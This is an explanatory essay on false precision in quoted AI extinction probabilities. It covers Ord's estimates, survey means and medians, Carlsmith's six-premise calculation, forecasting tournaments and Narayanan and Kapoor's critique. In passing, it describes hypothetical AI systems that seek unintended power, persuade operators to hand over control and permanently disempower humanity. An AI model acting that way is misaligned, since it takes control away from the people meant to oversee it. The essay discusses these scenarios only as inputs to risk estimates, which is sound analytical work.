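# False precision in AI extinction probabilities and its cost to credibility

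## What an exact extinction probability says, and where its digits come from

An extinction probability is a figure, such as 16 percent, that people quote for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. In conversation, people usually call it p(doom), but they use that label loosely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Researchers, company heads and campaigners state such numbers to show how serious they think the danger is. Critics answer that nobody can know the chance of an event that has never happened, and that exact-looking digits imply knowledge the speaker does not have.

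The 16 percent figure probably comes from a fraction in a book or an average in a survey. Neither measures how likely AI is to kill everyone, and they describe different events.

### From "1 in 6" to a percentage

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord's term includes extinction and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The estimate covers every cause he considered, including nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI.

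Others leave out much of this when they repeat the figure. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, quotes Ord's phrase "existential catastrophe" in the opening lines, but the headline says "human extinction". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes to Ord a probability of human extinction by 2100 of "about one in six (16.7%)", which changes the outcome, shortens the period by some twenty years and adds a decimal. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes Ord's estimates, keeps the outcome right and writes "roughly seventeen percent". One in six is 16.67 percent, which rounds to 17, and a writer gets 16 only by dropping the decimals.

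The larger error is attributing the 16 percent to AI alone. Ord's estimate for AI was 1 in 10, and that too was for existential catastrophe. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* points out that this includes futures in which humanity survives but remains locked into a bad state, so Ord's figure for extinction by AI must be lower than 10 percent. Citing Ord for a 16 percent chance that AI will cause extinction therefore overstates his estimate by more than half.

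*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* collects the warnings Ord gives in his book, including that readers should not "take the estimates to be precise" and that their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude. In the caption of his table of risks, Ord writes that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower." Applied to 1 in 6, that gives a range of 1 in 18 to 1 in 2, or roughly 6 to 50 percent. For AI alone, the range is about 3 to 30 percent. The true values could fall outside these ranges, because "easily" allows for larger errors.

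Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioning 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The mean answer was 16.2 percent. A smaller survey in 2022 had produced 15.7 percent, which also rounds to 16. The question did specify AI as the cause, but the outcome was again broader than extinction, and there was no time limit. The median, the answer with half the respondents above it and half below, was 5 percent in both years, so "AI researchers say 16 percent" and "AI researchers say 5 percent" can both come from the same line of the same table.

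### Precision, accuracy and calibration

A subjective probability is how strongly a person believes that something will happen, whereas a frequency is measured by counting. If 120 out of 1,000 light bulbs from a factory fail within a year, the failure frequency is 12 percent, and anyone who doubts it can recount the bulbs. If a woman is 70 percent sure that her brother will come to a wedding, the number describes her state of mind. All extinction probabilities are subjective in this sense, including the survey average, which summarizes many people's beliefs.

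Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. "16.7 percent" is more precise than "about 20 percent", whether or not either is accurate. If a jar holds 412 sweets, a guess of 655 is more precise than a guess of "about 400" but much less accurate.

Counting the sweets settles a guess about the jar, but a single outcome can't settle whether a 20 percent forecast was right, because the forecast allows for the event either happening or not. Forecasts can instead be judged in large numbers by their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who announced a 20 percent chance of rain on fifty different days is well calibrated if it rained on about ten of them.

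Listeners also infer a number's precision from its digits, and the range they infer is called the implied interval. "30 percent" suggests a value between 25 and 35, while "31.5 percent" suggests one between 31.45 and 31.55. This convention comes from measurement, where the last digit reported is the last one the instrument can support, and many people follow it without having been taught it. False precision is stating a number more finely than the knowledge behind it allows. Someone who paces out a garden and reports its length as 23.47 metres is being falsely precise, even if the true length is closer to 23.47 metres than to 23, because pacing cannot distinguish the two.

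By this standard, "16.7 percent" represents Ord's estimate poorly. It implies an interval a tenth of a percentage point wide, but Ord's own factor of 3 allows a range of 44 points, more than four hundred times as wide.

Exact digits can appear without anyone meaning to exaggerate, because ordinary arithmetic produces them as a by-product in at least three ways.

### Converting a fraction

The simplest way to gain digits is to convert a fraction to a percentage, as happened with Ord's estimate of "1 in 6". By the usual rounding convention, "1 in 6" covers anything between 1 in 5.5 and 1 in 6.5, or 18.2 to 15.4 percent, and listeners probably take it even more loosely. Written as 17 percent, the same estimate has an implied interval one percentage point wide, and written as 16.7 percent, its interval is a tenth of a point wide. Converting "1 in 6" to 16.7 percent therefore cuts the apparent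 uncertainty by a factor of 28 without adding any information about the future.

The effect is larger with bigger fractions. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) gave the figure as 33. If the nearest alternatives are one in two and one in four, "one in three" covers about 29 to 40 percent, whereas "33 percent" covers only 32.5 to 33.5. A speaker who picks a fraction because it sounds rough can't stop an editor from converting it to a percentage that sounds more precise.

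### Multiplying guesses

An estimate also gains digits when someone breaks a question into steps, guesses the probability of each and multiplies them. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considers one path to catastrophe, in which people build capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation, the systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control. The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, which is why the probabilities can be multiplied.

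| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them exist | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
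| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The exact product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051376, or 5.1376 percent. That figure has five digits, but the six inputs are guesses that all end in 0 or 5 when written as percentages. Carlsmith reported about 5 percent, adding that the true figure should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher to allow for routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, and that "small differences are in the noise anyway".

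The noise in the product grows with the possible error in each guess. If Carlsmith meant each of his six factors only to the nearest five points, 65 percent could stand for anything between 62.5 and 67.5 percent. Moving all six factors down or up together by 2.5 points gives a range of 3.9 to 6.6 percent for the product.

| Change to every factor | Product if all are lower | Product if all are higher |
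|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percentage points | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 5 percentage points | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 percentage points | 1.6% | 12.7% |

In the 10-point case, the last factor is capped at 100 percent on the high side. A change of ten points is modest for a guess about technology and politics decades ahead, and few people could say why they believe 40 percent rather than 50. Yet the high end of the bottom row is almost eight times the low end.

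The reason is that relative errors add up in a product. For small changes, the relative change in the result is approximately the sum of the relative changes in the factors:

Δp / p ≈ Δf₁/f₁ + Δf₂/f₂ + … + Δf₆/f₆

A five-point change to a 95 percent factor changes the result by about 5 percent, but the same change to a 40 percent factor changes it by 12.5 percent, so the small factors deserve most of the scrutiny. Two of Carlsmith's six factors are 40 percent. The relative changes from moving each of the six by five points add up to 52 percent of the result.

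The six errors need not all point the same way, and if they are independent, they partly cancel. If each factor is typically off by five points, the product is then typically off by about 22 percent of its value. That gives a range of roughly 4 to 6.3 percent, which "about 5 percent" would summarize reasonably well. But independence is a generous assumption, because all six guesses come from one person with one general outlook. Someone who is too gloomy about the difficulty of building safe systems is likely to be too gloomy about the chance of containing unsafe ones. Carlsmith tested both errors that move together and errors that vary independently. Using low-end and then high-end values for every premise gave answers from about 1 to about 40 percent. Sampling the values at random narrowed the range somewhat but, as Carlsmith observes, missed certain correlations. Carlsmith's central estimate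 also varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on mood.

An appendix to the report provides another check. In it, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises instead of six and assigns them 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.55 percent, which the appendix also rounds to about 5, so the two versions agree at one digit. If Carlsmith had kept the decimals, the report would have given 5.1 percent in one place and 4.6 percent in another for the same beliefs.

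The choice of steps can bias the result as well as make it less certain, and the digits show neither problem. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to pull the product down. Six steps at 90 percent each multiply to 53 percent, and ten multiply to 35 percent. Carlsmith lists this danger and adds that people may fail to imagine properly what the world would look like if the earlier premises had come true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound.

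In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that the estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but the note gives no new factors. Raising every factor by seven percentage points, with the last one capped at 100 percent, brings the product to 10.0 percent. Doubling one of the 40 percent factors and leaving the other five alone gives 10.3 percent. These are very different changes of mind, and a reader of the note cannot tell whether Carlsmith made either of them. "More than 10 percent" also has no upper limit, so the reader cannot tell how far the estimate moved.

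Readers may also attribute the product of such numbers to people who never held that estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* multiplies four factors to illustrate several outlooks on AI, and names one of the resulting scenarios after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. The paper warns that the values are its own illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to the people it quotes, but this warning is easy to lose when someone copies a row out of the table.

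### Pooling many answers

The third source of digits is averaging. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 5, 5, 20 and 50 percent, all round numbers. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent. The decimal comes from dividing the total, 81, by 5, and doesn't reflect what any of the five people believes.

These answers are invented, but their median and mean match those in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and they show how a minority of high answers can raise the mean to three times the median. Medians are less likely to have extra digits, because the middle answer is usually one that somebody gave, and people tend to give round numbers. The survey put three versions of its extinction question to different respondents, and the medians were 5, 10 and 5 percent, while the means were 16.2, 19.4 and 14.4 percent. A median does gain a decimal when it falls between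 two answers, as 7.5 falls between 5 and 10, or when many respondents answer in fractions of a percent. The medians from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which are often cited in this debate, therefore need the same care as means.

A mean of many answers can measure average opinion precisely, but even as a measure of opinion, the decimal in 16.2 percent is doubtful. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, which with 1,321 respondents gives the mean a standard error of about 0.6 points. A second sample from the same population could easily have produced 15.5 or 17 percent. The survey supports "about 16 percent" as the average opinion of researchers like those who replied, though only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

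The wording of the question matters more than the size of the sample. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment through AI advances in general, so it cannot be more likely, yet its mean was 3 points higher and its median twice as high. Another question in the same survey asked respondents to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, and they gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9 percent. A journalist could correctly quote 9, 14.4, 16.2 or 19.4 percent from this one survey, and the differences between these figures are much larger than the fractions of a point given in three of them.

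Averaging can also hide how coarse the original answers were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University that asked a similar question but offered ranges as answers. The median answer before the event was the range from 40 to 60 percent, and the paper reports a mean of 50.5 percent, which was not among the options. It compares that number with the AI researchers' 16.2 percent as though the two decimals were of the same kind.

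Sometimes the event a probability refers to changes as well. Scribner's article on how AI might kill everyone includes a chart of expert estimates, in which "dangerous AI capabilities" ranks highest at 21.5 percent. The estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that counts an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses by 2030. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, and a failure could qualify on financial losses alone, without killing anyone. A reader who saw 21.5 percent under that headline and took it for an extinction probability would be wrong about the event, and changing the digits would not correct the mistake.

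Pooled estimates can also come from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the question from the researchers' survey to 241 language models from 33 developers and averaged five runs of each. Unlike Grace and colleagues, Kauk required a 90 percent interval and a brief explanation along with each probability.

### Three complaints about a number

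People who dislike a figure such as "16.7 percent" may object that it has too many digits, that there should be no figure at all, or that the speaker has not explained where it comes from. They often raise several of these objections at once, but each can apply without the others, and answering one may not answer the rest.

Someone can object to false precision and still accept putting a number on extinction, provided the number is no more precise than the knowledge behind it. The objection applies to 16.7 percent as a version of Ord's estimate, and would apply to 5.1376 percent had Carlsmith printed that, but it does not apply to "1 in 6" or "about 5 percent". Counting decimals is only a rough test for false precision, because the last digits carry most of the meaning close to 0 or 100 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, as Scribner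 reports. Rounding that to 99 percent would raise the chance of escape from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A better test is whether the speaker has grounds for choosing the stated number over nearby ones.

A more radical complaint is that any subjective probability of extinction is too poorly grounded to state as a number, so "roughly 15 percent" is as bad as 16.7. Scribner comes close to this view in writing that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI killing off humanity. Many who say such things do not apply them consistently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but he also gave an estimate of 10 to 20 percent. LeCun also calls every guess a wild one, yet he says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which compares two probabilities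 without giving numbers. Both seem to object more to the authority that listeners grant to a number than to having an opinion about the odds.

The complaint about method is that public statements regularly give a probability without all the information that should come with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a catastrophe, requires anyone who applies its framework to supply a definition of the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the assessment. A note on personal estimates in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent without specifying a period. The same note reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent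 within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither figure has too many digits, but Irving's has no deadline and Williams's assumes no new rules, so it makes little sense to say that Williams is twenty points more worried than Irving.

Carlsmith's original estimate stands up well to the complaint about method. He defines the event, sets a date, argues for each premise and shows the multiplication, so a critic can change one factor and see how the result changes. Someone who objects to any number at all will still object, and might say that six invented numbers are worse than one. His later estimate of "more than 10 percent" is no more precise than the first, but he gives it without the working, so it is open to the complaint about method.

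Rounding an estimate changes only its digits. If Ord's estimate has been attached to the wrong cause and outcome, changing 16.7 percent to "about 15 percent" doesn't correct that, and it gives no reason to believe the estimate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relayed a bound of "more than 10 percent" that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave in September 2026. A bound like this also avoids the appearance of exactness, but a listener still needs an argument for why the floor is 10 percent and not 2.

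## The case that the numbers are made up

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against using extinction probabilities. They argue that such forecasts give governments no sound basis for action and often mislead them. They object to basing laws on these numbers, for example a restriction on releasing AI models openly, because such laws burden people who may not share the fear behind them. They don't object to scholars studying the forecasts or companies using them to plan.

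Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would take them seriously without asking for evidence. A probability isn't credible on its own, but people forget this because most of the probabilities they see come from a tested method. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three for extinction by AI.

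### Nothing to count and no theory to calculate from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of similar cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared the situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge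 whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Some forecasters start from the comparison even though they accept that it is weak. *Forecasting AI overview* describes an attempt to build a reference class for AI catastrophes from historical catastrophes and extinctions, because most expert forecasters consider this a strong baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the problem a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a philosophical essay against p(doom), takes a stricter position from the philosopher Alan Hájek, that anyone giving a one-off event a probability must first decide what kind of event it is. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability.

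Hájek's argument applies to any single event, not just extinction, and people make useful forecasts of single events such as next year's election or one driver's accident. Extinction estimates differ in that they change much more with the choice of comparison, and a large dataset doesn't necessarily fix that. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the curve fits attacks across only three orders of magnitude, and it has to be extended across seven more to reach eight billion deaths. If it bends slightly downwards, the probability falls by a factor of a thousand or more.

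A theory can sometimes supply a probability when there are no past cases to count. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and he can predict everything else the man will do. Asteroids are the nearest real example. Astronomers can infer how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent physics for AI. Researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address loss of control.

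By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, Carlsmith's six premises are not a theory of this kind but personal judgement, because their probabilities are guesses.

A reader's comment under the essay also argues that AI has no baseline for measuring a law's effect, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A government needs an estimate of what happens without a law to know how much the law would reduce the danger. For an asteroid, that is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. For the climate, it is the warming that follows if nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. With AI, an extinction probability of 10 percent does not show whether the forecaster assumed a great deal of safety work or very little.

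### Feelings dressed up as numbers

That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is how widely the numbers differ, even among people who have studied the question for months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that Tetlock helped to found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have a strong record on short-term questions. They debated for months, and those who changed other people's minds earned money. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as follows.

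| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. They also read the forecasters' reasons. Few forecasters relied on a quantitative model, and most speculated much as other people do. For example, they suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

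Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the risk at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

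An estimate can depend even more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction by AI was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". According to titotal, their median was 1 in 30 million. The estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 without any new information about AI. Because the survey changed both the format and the examples, nobody can tell which caused the drop, and experts may be less suggestible than the public. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the graduates were reporting a probability they already had in mind.

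All these figures describe opinion in 2022 and 2023, before several years of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel on the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the panel's overall estimates and the combined forecasts of four leading language models on a nearly identical question.

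| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These probabilities cover catastrophes of this size, not only extinction. An expert who answers consistently must therefore give extinction an equal or lower probability, so the median for extinction by 2100 could be at most 5 percent. The survey also separates slow from rapid progress, which partly answers the reader's complaint about the missing baseline, but a government still cannot use it to work out the effect of a particular law.

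Individual estimates have not converged either. Turner's estimate of one in three within ten years came out in the same autumn as these forecasts. Irving gave 50 percent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarized his essay in TIME, he said he was not claiming precision but wanted to show that the most basic debates about AI safety remain open.

A wide spread proves that many of the estimates are badly wrong, but some may still be better founded than others, because two people can disagree by a factor of eight when only one of them has good reasons. A listener could decide whom to believe by examining their reasons or their track records.

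### What a track record can show

Most people trust weather forecasters without hearing their reasoning because the forecasts have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can earn the same trust for a forecast of extinction. If someone who had called many elections correctly predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the prediction. Past success is evidence only about similar questions, so without a reference class for extinction, forecasters lack a relevant record as well as past cases to base the forecast on. A forecast for 2100 would also take decades to check, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check it.

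They argue that even for ordinary rare events, a track record would not reveal that a forecaster greatly exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so G reports an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 as a hundred times likelier than it is. F is plainly the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for their scores to show it.

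The answer depends on the scoring rule, the formula used to grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the error adds an expected penalty of (q − p)². G makes this error only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, where the penalty averages 0.01² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003. Since these events are a hundredth of the total, F's average advantage over all events is about 0.0000003. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty for G's error is larger under this rule, but F's average advantage is still only about 0.000025.

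Luck easily hides differences this small. A forecaster who rightly gives an event 70 percent scores well if it happens and badly if it does not, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1. Averaging more forecasts reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number. For the noise to shrink to the size of F's advantage, the number of forecasts N must be about

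N ≈ 0.1 ÷ (average advantage)²

That gives about 160 million forecasts for the log score and 900 billion for the Brier score, which Narayanan and Kapoor round to a hundred million and a trillion. At one forecast a minute, around the clock, a hundred million would take 190 years. Lowering G's floor from 1 percent to 0.5 percent multiplies the number of forecasts needed by 16 under the log score and by 64 under the Brier score.

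From this they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". That goes too far, because the enormous numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. If both answered the same questions, they would give identical answers to 99 percent of them, and luck on those questions would affect both scores equally, so only the rare events would separate the two. About a hundred thousand shared questions would then be enough to tell F and G apart under either score, and about a thousand if someone chose only questions on which the true chance was below 1 percent.

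| Scoring rule | F's average advantage | Forecasts needed, different questions | Forecasts needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.000025 | about 100 million | about 100,000 |
| Brier score | 0.0000003 | about 1 trillion | about 100,000 |

Large exaggerations are even easier to find by checking calibration. If G gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be strong evidence that G's figures were too high, because the chance of such a run would be only 5 percent if they were right. So the thought experiment shows that an average score over everyday questions is almost no guide to a forecaster's judgement of tiny risks, not that this judgement is impossible to test. The thought experiment still applies to extinction, because even a thousand resolved questions about rare power cuts and bank failures would not be questions about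 AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was, so the record favours neither the worried nor the calm. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Both findings support Narayanan and Kapoor.

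The tournament's resolved questions also count against their 2024 advice that, if people must use its numbers, they should put more trust in the superforecasters' lower figures. The advice was based on forecasting specialists having generally done better than subject experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. They gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the subject experts gave 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave it 24.6 percent.

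Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but also underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year, and it did. Underestimating the speed of progress is different from underestimating the danger, but the expert panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Anyone who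 expected slow progress therefore probably gave too low a figure by their own reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have forecasters predict milestones such as test results and economic effects. The superforecasters got these questions wrong, but at least their error became clear within three years.

### Whether the estimates run too high

Guesses could err in either direction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to join the groups that discuss it, where they can show commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). Many forecasters come from the same circles. Averaging their answers does not remove a shared bias. Election forecasters would discover such a bias after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't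 be checked this way.

titotal describes another way in which estimates rise, and calls it humility bias. Someone asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years might answer 5 percent, because being 99 percent sure of anything sounds arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the modest-sounding answer is 700 times too high.

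The scoring rules may push in the same direction, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives it a 1 percent chance receives almost no penalty if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the log score rewards reporting the mean, 3.4 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what the forecaster really believes. But the mean is the right figure for making decisions. A person who picked at random among three lottery tickets with those chances of winning would win 3.4 percent of the time.

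Estimates can also be too low. titotal lists two biases that could have this effect: normalcy bias, which is the expectation that the future will resemble the present, and the wish to avoid frightening information. Multiplying many steps can have the same effect, as Carlsmith recognized. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had an even chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. The stages were probably linked, so a candidate who survived the early ones had a much better than even chance of surviving the rest.

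Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters may underestimate the risk. In a footnote, they say they find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them out because the burden of evidence is unequal. High estimates need defending because people who want to restrict others' freedom are citing them. A low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used it to call for restrictions.

This is a reasonable rule about who must justify a law, but a one-sided way to judge probabilities, because the reasons for doubting a figure do not depend on who uses it. No reference class or theory supports 0.01 percent any more than 10 percent. The Cosmos Institute's essay applies its standard more evenly and also rejects investor Marc Andreessen's figure of 0 percent, since nobody can rule out an event merely because it has never happened.

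### What a government can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must explain the risk estimates it acts on, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race need not, because people can take the odds or leave them. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts open AI models must therefore do more than cite a forecaster's 10 percent estimate, and must be able to explain the danger to the companies and users who lose by the restriction.

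This problem is more urgent because the stakes are so large. If a government weighs each outcome by its probability, a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths, while a 0.01 percent chance counts as 800,000. Nobody can justify either figure, yet the choice between them changes the result a hundredfold. For people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, the loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that God exists.

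One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to the essay's own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of an existential catastrophe. That claim is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can tell which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend the claim in a later essay. They recommend policies that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepts this but asks whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

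Irving starts from much the same ignorance but wants AI development to pause now, because he expects the disagreements to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. The two sides differ less over the probability than over what a government must justify. Narayanan and Kapoor want the state to justify restricting people. Someone who thinks the state must also justify letting companies endanger its citizens will not accept that the burden falls only on those who want restrictions.

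Governments can also act without agreeing on a probability, as the Cosmos Institute points out they do when they prepare for pandemics. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that they can reverse, and set levels of observable harm at which they will do more. They still have to judge roughly how likely the danger is, since they don't prepare for threats they consider far-fetched, but they don't have to choose between 1 and 3 percent.

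### Lina Khan's 15 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extinction probabilities are even a good way to show concern, which defenders sometimes say is their only purpose. They give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, or about one chance in seven that the worst happens. Her remark bewildered experts.

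In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, an expert begins with a vague fear and perhaps some reasons for it. When asked for a probability, the expert says 15 percent and leaves out the reasons. A policymaker who hears the figure has, like most people, little training in thinking about very large or very small numbers, and so puts it in a category such as "low" or "alarming". The policymaker ends up with a vague feeling too, which may be the opposite of the expert's. The number has added only the impression that someone calculated it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification", and they praise the bluntness of a statement on AI risk by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, although they strongly disagree with it.

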